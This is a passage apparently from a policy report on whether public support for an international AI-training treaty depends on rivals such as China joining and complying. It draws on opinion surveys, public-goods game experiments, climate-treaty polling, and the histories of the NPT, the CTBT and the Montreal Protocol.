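People's fears about AI may not show what they want from a treaty. Respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their top concerns, yet proposals to protect personal data got the most support in the experiment. Gallego and colleagues can't explain this, but they wonder whether people think governments can do more about data.

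### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people want international rules on AI, which a preference for broad agreements over narrow ones doesn't show. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

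Safety mattered most. A proposal to protect people from AI harms was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one to promote innovation (about 56% against 44%). International rules were only about 3 points more likely to win than national ones, although the gap was larger for military AI.

Even that small advantage for international rules was missing in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in leading AI countries are less willing to embrace international rules because their countries have a competitive position to protect. That fits the fear of being left behind, but the experiment didn't vary countries' competitive positions, so it can't confirm the explanation. Chinese respondents may instead trust their own government more than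 a foreign body.

The result also doesn't show that people who chose national rules would reject a treaty. Respondents had to choose between national and international regulation, but a treaty limiting AI training would need national laws to enforce it. "International level" could also mean anything from voluntary standards to inspections. When respondents rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale on average.

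About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about where they got their news. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded these people, the preferences were slightly stronger, so inattention seems to have weakened the results without reversing them.

### Whom would Americans trust to enforce a treaty?

A treaty needs inspectors, and people who distrust them may not be reassured by their inspections. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults through a RAND panel in March and April 2025. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey describes opinion but can't show what would change it.

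The researchers asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another answer picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that someone distrusts every candidate. The difference matters for a treaty because an agency can win over undecided people more easily than people who think nobody should have the job.

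Concern about China did not rule out trust in international bodies. On a ten-point scale, 72% of respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six or higher. Each extra point of concern was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", but with no significant difference in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point in how important respondents considered monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing the partnership.

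Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept oversight by institutions outside the United States. Their figures only partly support this, because people who worried about China leaned towards American institutions without clearly turning against multinational ones. A multinational partnership that operates AI systems might also be a laboratory shared by allies, which is quite different from an agency that inspects American and Chinese data centres.

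Trust would be lower if each country instead relied on the other's government to report on itself. Xiaojun Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026) used parallel surveys in the two countries and found that people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. An inspectorate that belongs to neither side avoids the worst of this problem, provided both publics see it as neutral.

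### Adding China to the question

Two American organisations with a stake in the result tested how thinking about China affects people's support for limits on AI. Neither randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the survey.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. In its summary, the project gives advice on using the results and notes that raising this threat can soften support for restrictions.

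| | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer rapid development | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 15% | 17% |

The shift may understate or overstate the effect of mentioning China. Some people stick to their first answer because they don't want to seem inconsistent. Others notice that the pollster has just brought up a threat and give the answer this seems to invite. Asking half the sample about China from the start would have avoided both problems.

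The 16-point fall in support for limits doesn't measure how many people would support limits only if China also stopped, either. People with that view who already had China in mind would have answered the first question accordingly and had no reason to change their answer. Others may have changed their answer because the threat alarmed them, even though they would still want rapid development if China stopped.

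The same survey found that 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Since 50% still preferred American limits after considering China, at least 24% must have wanted limits at home while doubting that China would keep to an agreement. These people come close to supporting at least mild unilateral restraint, though "limits" could mean much less than a halt. The finding is more persuasive because the organisation behind the survey was looking for arguments against restrictions.

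In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, had YouGov ask 1,118 Americans five questions. Each question presented, in different words, the argument that it is better for the United States to have powerful AI than for China to have it. Vox reported that a majority rejected the argument every time. In one version, 67% agreed that the country should restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

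Five similar results make it less likely that one odd phrase produced the majority. They show that many Americans would accept limits despite the risk of falling behind. But all five questions mentioned China, so there is no version without it to show how much that risk reduces support. The 67% version also referred only to American *companies* falling behind, which may sound less serious than the country losing a military lead.

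The figures, 50% and 67%, differ in the direction one would expect from the two organisations' aims. Still, in both surveys more people chose limits than opposed them after the question mentioned China.

### When a rival is already building

The closest experiments on how a rival's actions affect public opinion concern autonomous weapons. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed these weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) questioned how firm that opposition was. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

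In a later lecture, Horowitz said that people were also more likely to support autonomous weapons after reading that other countries were developing them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" when they learn that adversaries already have such programmes. If the same holds for advanced AI, news that China had refused a treaty and was still building could sharply reduce American support for restraint.

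In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's design asked respondents to make favourable assumptions about the weapons. Telling people that a weapon works and saves their own soldiers settles much of the argument in its favour. Describing a rival's programme is less one-sided, because people may then want either a matching weapon or a ban that covers both countries. Someone can support a weapon that a rival is developing and also support a treaty against it, so we can't tell from Horowitz's result which they would prefer.

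Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on the kind of enemy than on what the enemy is doing. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a four-country experiment in which respondents were told that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference to support for using the weapons, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect it. The enemy was hostile in both versions, so the experiment did not test whether a rival's restraint would make people more restrained.

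Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that some people may see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. This is a correlation that other differences between respondents could explain, but campaigners still have reason to test whether warnings about AI build support for a treaty or for an arms programme.

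### The experiment that would measure conditional support

A simple experiment could measure conditional support directly. Every respondent would read about the same binding treaty, which stops companies from training AI systems above a certain size, and the same account of the dangers and benefits. Researchers would randomly vary what respondents read about other countries, then ask all of them whether the United States should take part.

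In the design below, the first version describes full participation with inspections. The next four each change one thing, so a fall in support suggests which meaning of "only if every country complies" respondents have in mind.

| What respondents read about other countries | What a fall in support, compared with the first version, would suggest |
|---|---|
| Every country has joined, and inspectors can check all data centres | (the basis for comparison) |
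| China has refused and is still building | Support depends on China, for any of several reasons |
| A close ally, such as Britain, has refused and is still building | People think partial restraint is ineffective or unfair, since an ally poses little military threat |
| Every country has joined, but there are no inspections | People don't trust others to comply |
| A rich country that can't build advanced AI has refused | People object to unequal burdens, since this country adds no danger |
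| Nothing | People asked an ordinary poll question doubt that others would join or comply |

The difference in support between the first two versions would give the share of people whose support depends on China taking part. This assumes that hardly anyone would support a treaty *because* China had rejected it. In the two invented publics described earlier, the gap would be zero for the one with no conditional supporters and 50 points for the other.

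With about 770 people per version, the margin of error on each comparison would be roughly 5 percentage points. The experiment would need about 4,600 respondents, a tenth as many as Gallego and colleagues surveyed.

Getting respondents to believe what they read would be the hardest part. If three-quarters of Americans expect China to break its promises, many readers of the first version will expect it to cheat anyway, and the experiment will underestimate conditional support. Some may also infer that a treaty China has signed must favour China, or that the danger must be real if even China has agreed to stop. Researchers should therefore ask respondents afterwards how likely they think China is to hold back, how dangerous they think AI is and whom they think the treaty would benefit.

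Researchers could also adapt the conjoint experiments by replacing "160 out of 195 countries" with named members, such as "the United States and its allies" or "the United States and China", and by letting people reject both proposals. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) has already tested how country coverage affects support for global climate and redistribution policies, with 12,000 respondents in eleven countries.

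A follow-up question could separate views on whether China joins from views on whether it complies. Respondents who support the treaty would read that, a year later, inspectors have found a secret Chinese training run. They would then choose whether the United States should leave at once, suspend its own limits until China stops, or keep its limits and impose penalties. People who support joining only if China joins may still be willing to stay after a violation, and a treaty with their support would be much harder to break than one whose supporters would leave at once.

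## Experiments on cooperation when others may not cooperate

No experiment has measured how support for an AI treaty depends on whether other countries join, but researchers have often tested how people respond when others may not cooperate. Economists have people play laboratory games in which a selfish choice earns them real money. Political scientists describe climate policies to large national samples and vary what they say other countries are doing. Neither method can show what a government would do. The games test behavior at small stakes, often with students as players, and the surveys record only what citizens say they would support, which commits them to nothing.

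### One round of a public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common project that benefits everyone equally, including members who put in nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributed a token lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

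In an example from the paper, the players contribute 4, 5, 6 and 8 tokens. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays each player 9.2.

| Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the project | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 9.2 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 21.2 |

All four end with more than the 20 tokens they started with, but the least generous player does best. If everyone contributed everything, each would end with 32. If three contributed everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fourth would end with 44 and the others with 24. Counted in tokens, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for four players, because a player always ends with more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

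### How people respond to others' contributions

Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics, to fill in a table with how much they would contribute if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen player in each group, the table determined the real contribution, so an insincere answer could cost money. The students played only once, so they couldn't gain by building a reputation.

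Of the 44 participants, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good when others do and stop when others don't. Another 13 were free-riders who entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others' average contribution up to 10 tokens but gave less and less as it rose above that. The remaining three fitted none of these types.

Unlike free-riders, conditional cooperators need to know what the others will do, and for them the game is closer to an assurance game. But they usually don't require everyone to comply before they cooperate. On average, the students gave more as the others gave more, even when the others didn't give everything. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only four matched it exactly.

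This discount may help explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays many rounds. Even without it, one free-rider can greatly reduce what the others give. Suppose three players who always match the others' previous average first give 20 tokens each, and a fourth always gives nothing. Each of the three sees an average of 13.3 and gives that in the second round, then 8.9 in the third and 5.9 in the fourth. Their contributions have fallen by 70%, although none of them has become more selfish. Fischbacher and colleagues call their explanation tentative because the students in their experiment played only one round.

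A penalty can target a free-rider without also hurting the people who cooperated, as matching the free-rider's low contribution does. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players punish one another at their own expense. Players punished free-riders heavily despite gaining no material benefit, and the punishment was most severe for those who fell furthest below the group's standard. The threat of punishment raised contributions.

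Purely selfish players would never pay for such a punishment, so penalties may be more credible than a theory of selfish players implies. That partly answers Barrett's worry that countries won't impose trade restrictions strong enough to work. However, a student who punishes a free-rider in an experiment loses a little money, while a government that punishes a large trading partner has to persuade an exporters' lobby first and can then lose export markets and provoke retaliation.

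### More members, higher support

*Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) is the best-known test of what people want from a climate treaty. The figures below come from the working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012). In the summer of 2012, Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 2,500 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent chose four times between two agreements that varied in cost, membership and enforcement.

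An agreement among 80 countries was 9 percentage points more likely to win than one among 20, and an agreement among 160 was 15 points more likely. Raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income ($107 a month for an average American household) lowered support by 10 points, so going from 20 members to 80 would almost make up for doubling the cost.

Bechtel and Scheve also varied the share of world emissions that the members produced. People preferred agreements that covered a larger share, though this had less effect than the number of members. Since the researchers varied the two separately, people must have valued extra members even when those members didn't increase the share of emissions covered. That suggests they cared about fairness or legitimacy as well as results. Other evidence points to a concern with results, because the number of members mattered most to the people most eager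 to solve the problem. Going from 20 members to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation, but by only 9 among the rest.

The survey also included a small public-goods game played for gift cards. Respondents who matched another player's generosity more closely than most were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a treaty. Some people therefore seem to bring the same attitude to treaties as to such games, which makes the Zurich results more relevant to treaties.

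Respondents wanted the costs spread widely. Agreements that divided them in proportion to emissions were about 5 to 7 points more popular than those that charged only rich countries. An agreement that charged rich countries more than poor ones was about as popular as the proportional ones. All the respondents lived in rich countries, so self-interest may explain part of this preference.

Respondents also preferred an independent commission to national governments that monitor themselves, but they were less keen on penalties. A small penalty made an agreement slightly more popular overall, though not in Britain or the United States, while medium and high penalties reduced support by 2 and 5 points. The survey described the penalties as what the average household would pay if the respondent's own country missed its targets, so people might be more supportive of penalties that others would pay.

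### Copying other countries or punishing them

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) found little public support for a country responding to a polluter by polluting more itself, which they call intrinsic reciprocity. They found a good deal of support for retaliating in another area, such as trade, which they call extrinsic reciprocity.

In 2009 the German Marshall Fund asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% wanted to do as much as possible and 21% wanted only to match others. The share who wanted only to match others ranged from 8% in Portugal to 39% in Turkey, and was 24% in the United States. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80% of those with an opinion wanted the country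 to cut emissions regardless of what others did. Just 9% wanted cuts only if both industrial and developing countries made them.

These figures may exaggerate people's willingness to act alone. The phrase "even if others do less" allows for others doing something, and respondents don't have to pay anything when they give a generous answer. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people had assumed that action would be free. In a World Bank survey of 16 countries, those who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally as those who didn't. But they still didn't have to pay those prices to answer the survey, which may partly explain why the Zurich experiment, which used real money, found so many more conditional cooperators.

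Tingley and Tomz then recruited 708 Americans online and asked what the United States should do if most other countries increased, maintained or reduced their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries stayed at current levels, and no lower if they burned more. It was 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones.

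Among individual respondents, 55% gave the same answer in every scenario, and 23% consistently wanted the United States to do more when other countries did more and less when they did less. Another 5% wanted the reverse, with the United States making up for others' pollution or relaxing when others cut theirs. In general, though, people were willing to join other countries in improving but not in getting worse. The sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

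The same respondents also read about a country that had promised to cut fossil fuel use, then greatly increased it. Half read that the country had only said it would cut its use, and half that it had signed a treaty. They could choose more than one response.

| The United States should | The country had only said it would cut | The country had signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Increase its own use of fossil fuels | 3% | 2% |
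| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% |

Support for cutting off trade was 14 points higher when the country had signed. A treaty may therefore help enforce itself by making voters angrier at countries that violate it. But even in the milder version, the country had broken its word, so a country that refused to join from the start might face less anger than the country in either version.

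### When other countries fail to cut

Politicians often say they can't act on climate change until other countries do, because their industries would lose out to foreign competitors. To test whether voters agree, Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer of ETH Zurich surveyed about 1,200 people in the United States and a similar number in India. Inside Science's *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* reports that the public in both countries was more willing to go first than its politicians assumed.

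Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), tested whether bad news about other countries weakens this willingness. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, which might leave it vulnerable if people stop supporting it when they see other countries miss theirs. About 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States made five choices between climate agreements. Some first read that other countries had increased or reduced their use of coal.

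The Chinese respondents hardly reacted. Bad news sometimes changed which features the Americans wanted in an agreement, but it didn't make them give up on having one. Those who read that China was burning more coal were more supportive of including China and of giving the agreement a formal legal basis. The clearest loss of support followed news that Britain had increased its coal use, which made people 12 points less likely to choose the most popular agreement, but more than 75% still chose it.

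That finding is weaker than it sounds. Respondents had to choose one of two agreements, so the experiment could not have detected an overall loss of support for agreements. Reading about rising coal use is also different from learning that a country has broken a promise. Cutting coal brings cleaner air at home, too. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer concede that this may have made people more willing to act alone, but they doubt that it explains the result.

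### Joining in and carrying on alone

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, argue that other countries' behaviour affects public support for climate action. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Support was 53% among those who read that their own country had decided to introduce one, and 59% among those who read that other major economies had decided to do so too.

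Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Participation by other countries raised support by 6 points and turned a doubtful majority into a clear one. But about nine in ten supporters of a joint tax would also have supported a unilateral one, assuming nobody supported the tax only if their country acted alone. The version that mentioned only one country didn't say that the others had refused, so some respondents probably assumed that other countries would do something too. An explicit refusal might have lowered support by more than 6 points.

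A second experiment, which included Americans, varied climate costs both at home and in other major economies. A very expensive policy at home lost 25 points of support when other countries paid very little and 21 points when they paid a great deal. People also liked agreements under which everyone paid the same. They preferred lower costs abroad as well as at home, whereas pure free-riders would have wanted other countries to pay as much as possible.

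The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Support tends to rise when researchers describe more countries joining, and it tends to hold up when they describe other countries failing. Tingley and Tomz saw both reactions in the same people, possibly because many people already assume that other countries are doing too little about the climate, so they learn nothing new from bad news but are surprised by good news. In a later paper, *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) also concluded that other countries' behaviour affects public support for domestic climate policy only in some circumstances.

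### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

If so many people would act alone, free-riding may not be holding climate policy back. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not a treaty was in force. In their view, the main struggle is inside each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. If they are right, a treaty designed to stop free-riding would address the wrong problem.

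But governments that ignore what others do may still be free-riding. In the Zurich game, a selfish player gives nothing whether the others give 0 tokens or 20. A selfish government would likewise make only the cuts worth making for their benefits at home, such as cleaner air, whatever its neighbours did. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much more a government would have cut if it had counted the benefits to other countries. Even then, powerful industries, rather than selfishness, might have kept it from cutting more.

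The two explanations can both be true. In *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) found that people who worked in polluting industries were about 7 points less likely to support climate cooperation, while people with a strong sense of reciprocity or altruism were about 10 points more likely to support it. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer point out that foreign inaction also gives domestic opponents an argument. A steel company that wants to avoid a carbon tax can say that the tax will only send jobs to countries without one.

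The same could happen with AI. A developer that would lose money from a limit on training could cite China's absence from the treaty as a reason to oppose the limit. If China joined, the developer would lose that argument but would still be opposed. Compensating developers or introducing the limit gradually might do more to reduce their opposition. However, Aklin and Mildenberger's argument is weaker for AI to the extent that governments fear a rival's army as well as their own companies' complaints.

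### What carries over to AI

Climate damage grows with each country's emissions, so a cut by one country helps slightly even if others don't cut. The Zurich game works the same way, since each token pays everyone 0.4 whatever the others do. With AI, one developer might cause a catastrophe after everyone else had stopped, so restraint by the others wouldn't bring the same dependable benefit. People who support unilateral climate policy because every cut helps may therefore have no similar reason to support unilateral restraint on AI.

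In the 2012 survey, the people most committed to climate cooperation were the most sensitive to the number of member countries. If attitudes to AI are similar, the people most worried about a catastrophe might also care most about holdouts, and a treaty could lose its strongest supporters if a country able to build advanced AI stayed out. Gallego and colleagues found a similar preference for broad agreements on AI, although countries that can't build advanced AI would add little safety by joining.

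Military risk is a more serious difference. A country that cuts emissions alone may pay more for energy and lose some industry, but it rarely has to fear that this will let its rivals overpower it. In the Zurich game, three players who contribute everything alongside one free-rider still end with 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed. By contrast, a country that gave up advanced AI while a rival built it could end up worse off than if both had built it. The finding that about 80% of Americans would cut emissions regardless of what others do is therefore a poor guide to how many would accept unilateral restraint on AI. In the 2024 Public First poll, far fewer were willing to let China take the lead.

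Many more than 3% of voters might want to resume AI development after a rival breaks a treaty, because doing so could be a form of defence. Burning more coal to punish another country for doing the same harms the country that retaliates and does nothing to protect it. Tingley and Tomz left arms control, which is a closer parallel to an AI treaty, to future research.

Support for other penalties seems more likely to carry over to AI. People in both the laboratory and the surveys were willing to punish free-riders, and their possible reasons, such as anger at a broken promise, aren't specific to climate change. If a treaty has the same effect on opinion about AI, getting a distrusted rival to join has an advantage even if the rival later cheats, because voters would be more willing to support sanctions against it.

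However, promising to stop only if others do may not win much support abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Only unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious climate policy. With AI, a government could start with an unconditional step that does little to weaken its military, such as publishing safety tests, and offer to limit training only if others do the same. Nobody has tested whether such a step would persuade a rival's public.

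## How past treaties dealt with countries that refused or cheated

Several past treaties have achieved a good deal without full membership, and rivals have often kept their promises, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons for nearly twenty years. This record is evidence against two claims people often make about an AI treaty, that it would be useless unless every country joined and that rivals always cheat.

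### Nuclear weapons: a treaty that didn't wait for everyone

When governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The negotiators set a fairly low number of ratifications for the treaty to take effect. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text, required ratification by only three specific states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and by any forty others. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

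The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places unequal obligations on its members. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear energy, and members with the technology agree to help them develop it.

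One clause also affects countries outside the treaty. Members may sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to states other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if IAEA safeguards cover the material involved. A holdout can still build a bomb, but it can't openly buy what it needs for one from members.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons or are thought to have them. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, hasn't joined either, but few people worry about it. North Korea joined in 1985, never came into compliance, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Leaving the treaty is easy, because a member needs only to give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

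Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 25 or 30 that people had feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American allies could rely on American protection and many countries never wanted the expense. But the treaty has been useful even with four nuclear-armed countries outside it, and no member except North Korea has withdrawn. However, an AI treaty that left nine developers would still have failed if any one of them could cause a global catastrophe.

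### When inspectors find a violation

Inspections have missed serious cheating. Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up stronger inspection rights, which members may accept or decline.

Catching a violator doesn't guarantee a penalty. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The board reported Iran again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a new penalty as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any Council action. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would have no way to punish the United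 States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each could veto a penalty against itself.

Israel and the United States tried force instead, bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. Before the first strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors have since had no access to the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the agency couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The strikes may have set Iran's programme back, but other governments now know less about it.

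They also gave Iranian politicians an argument for leaving. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman who said the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected the country from attack. Withdrawal was still only a demand in mid-November 2026, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Both outlets are close to the Iranian state. The threat of force deters cheating only if compliance brings safety, because a country that complies and is bombed anyway has no reason to stay. Iran had not fully complied, but other governments may still conclude that compliance would not protect them.

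### The test ban that needs 44 countries

NPT members hold regular conferences to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The last three conferences ended without one. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, Russia objected in 2022, and a dispute between the United States and Iran prevented agreement in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The treaty remained in force each time because its obligations don't depend on these documents. Requiring everyone's consent does much more damage when a treaty needs that consent to take effect.

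The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, so that no country would be bound while a capable rival was not bound. Many conditional supporters of an AI treaty would want this rule.

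Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The negotiators kept India on the list of required states even though it objected and had said before the text was final that it would not sign.

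Even without India, the odds were poor. If each of the 44 countries had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been about 10%. In fact, 35 of them (80%) ratified.

Some countries that have not ratified the CTBT have set conditions. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports Egypt's view that any call for the treaty to take effect must also address disarmament by the nuclear powers and universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has not joined. Russia said it was revoking its CTBT ratification to match the American position. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBT's organisation, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together.

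Yet countries have almost stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The halt began before the treaty, as the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped by the end of 1992. They had plenty of data from earlier tests and could rely increasingly on computer simulations. But the treaty organisation has built a monitoring network that, according to Floyd, can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world. A government that resumed testing would be noticed, and others would probably follow. Russia's deputy foreign minister has said that his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

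This informal restraint is fragile. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". The CTBT would allow on-site inspections to settle such an accusation, but only once it is in force. Even then, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026), the harshest penalty for a violator would be referral to the United Nations, and a member could leave on six months' notice.

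A lower threshold would have helped only partly. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have bound Britain, France and many others long ago, and they could have demanded inspections of one another. The United States would still not be bound, because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The rule requiring all 44 ratifications didn't cause that vote, but it let nine countries prevent the treaty from binding the 179 that have ratified it.

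### Ozone: making it expensive to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. No single small country could therefore delay the treaty, and small countries couldn't bring it into force without the large consumers. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

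The negotiators then made it costly to stay outside. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to ban imports of listed products containing them. They also had to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

The protocol also gave members a reason not to sell the chemicals to non-members. It measured a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member then had to count all 100 against its limit, instead of 80.

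A non-member could escape the import bans if it submitted data and the members found it was fully obeying the limits. The protocol therefore punished countries for refusing to cut back, not merely for refusing to sign.

Trade bans alone didn't satisfy poorer countries, which had done little to cause ozone depletion. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave those with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but only vague promises of money. China and India were not among the original signatories and held out for more. In 1990 the members agreed to an amendment that set up a fund to pay for the switch to safer chemicals and took effect in August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually followed. A conditional supporter who had insisted on universal membership in 1987 would eventually have got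 it, but only because other countries went ahead without waiting for everyone to join.

The ozone layer is recovering. *Montreal Protocol*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites projections that the layer will return to 1980 levels by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers also violated the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers used other measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers. No country used the violation to justify resuming production. Scientists could detect it because CFC-11 leaks into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

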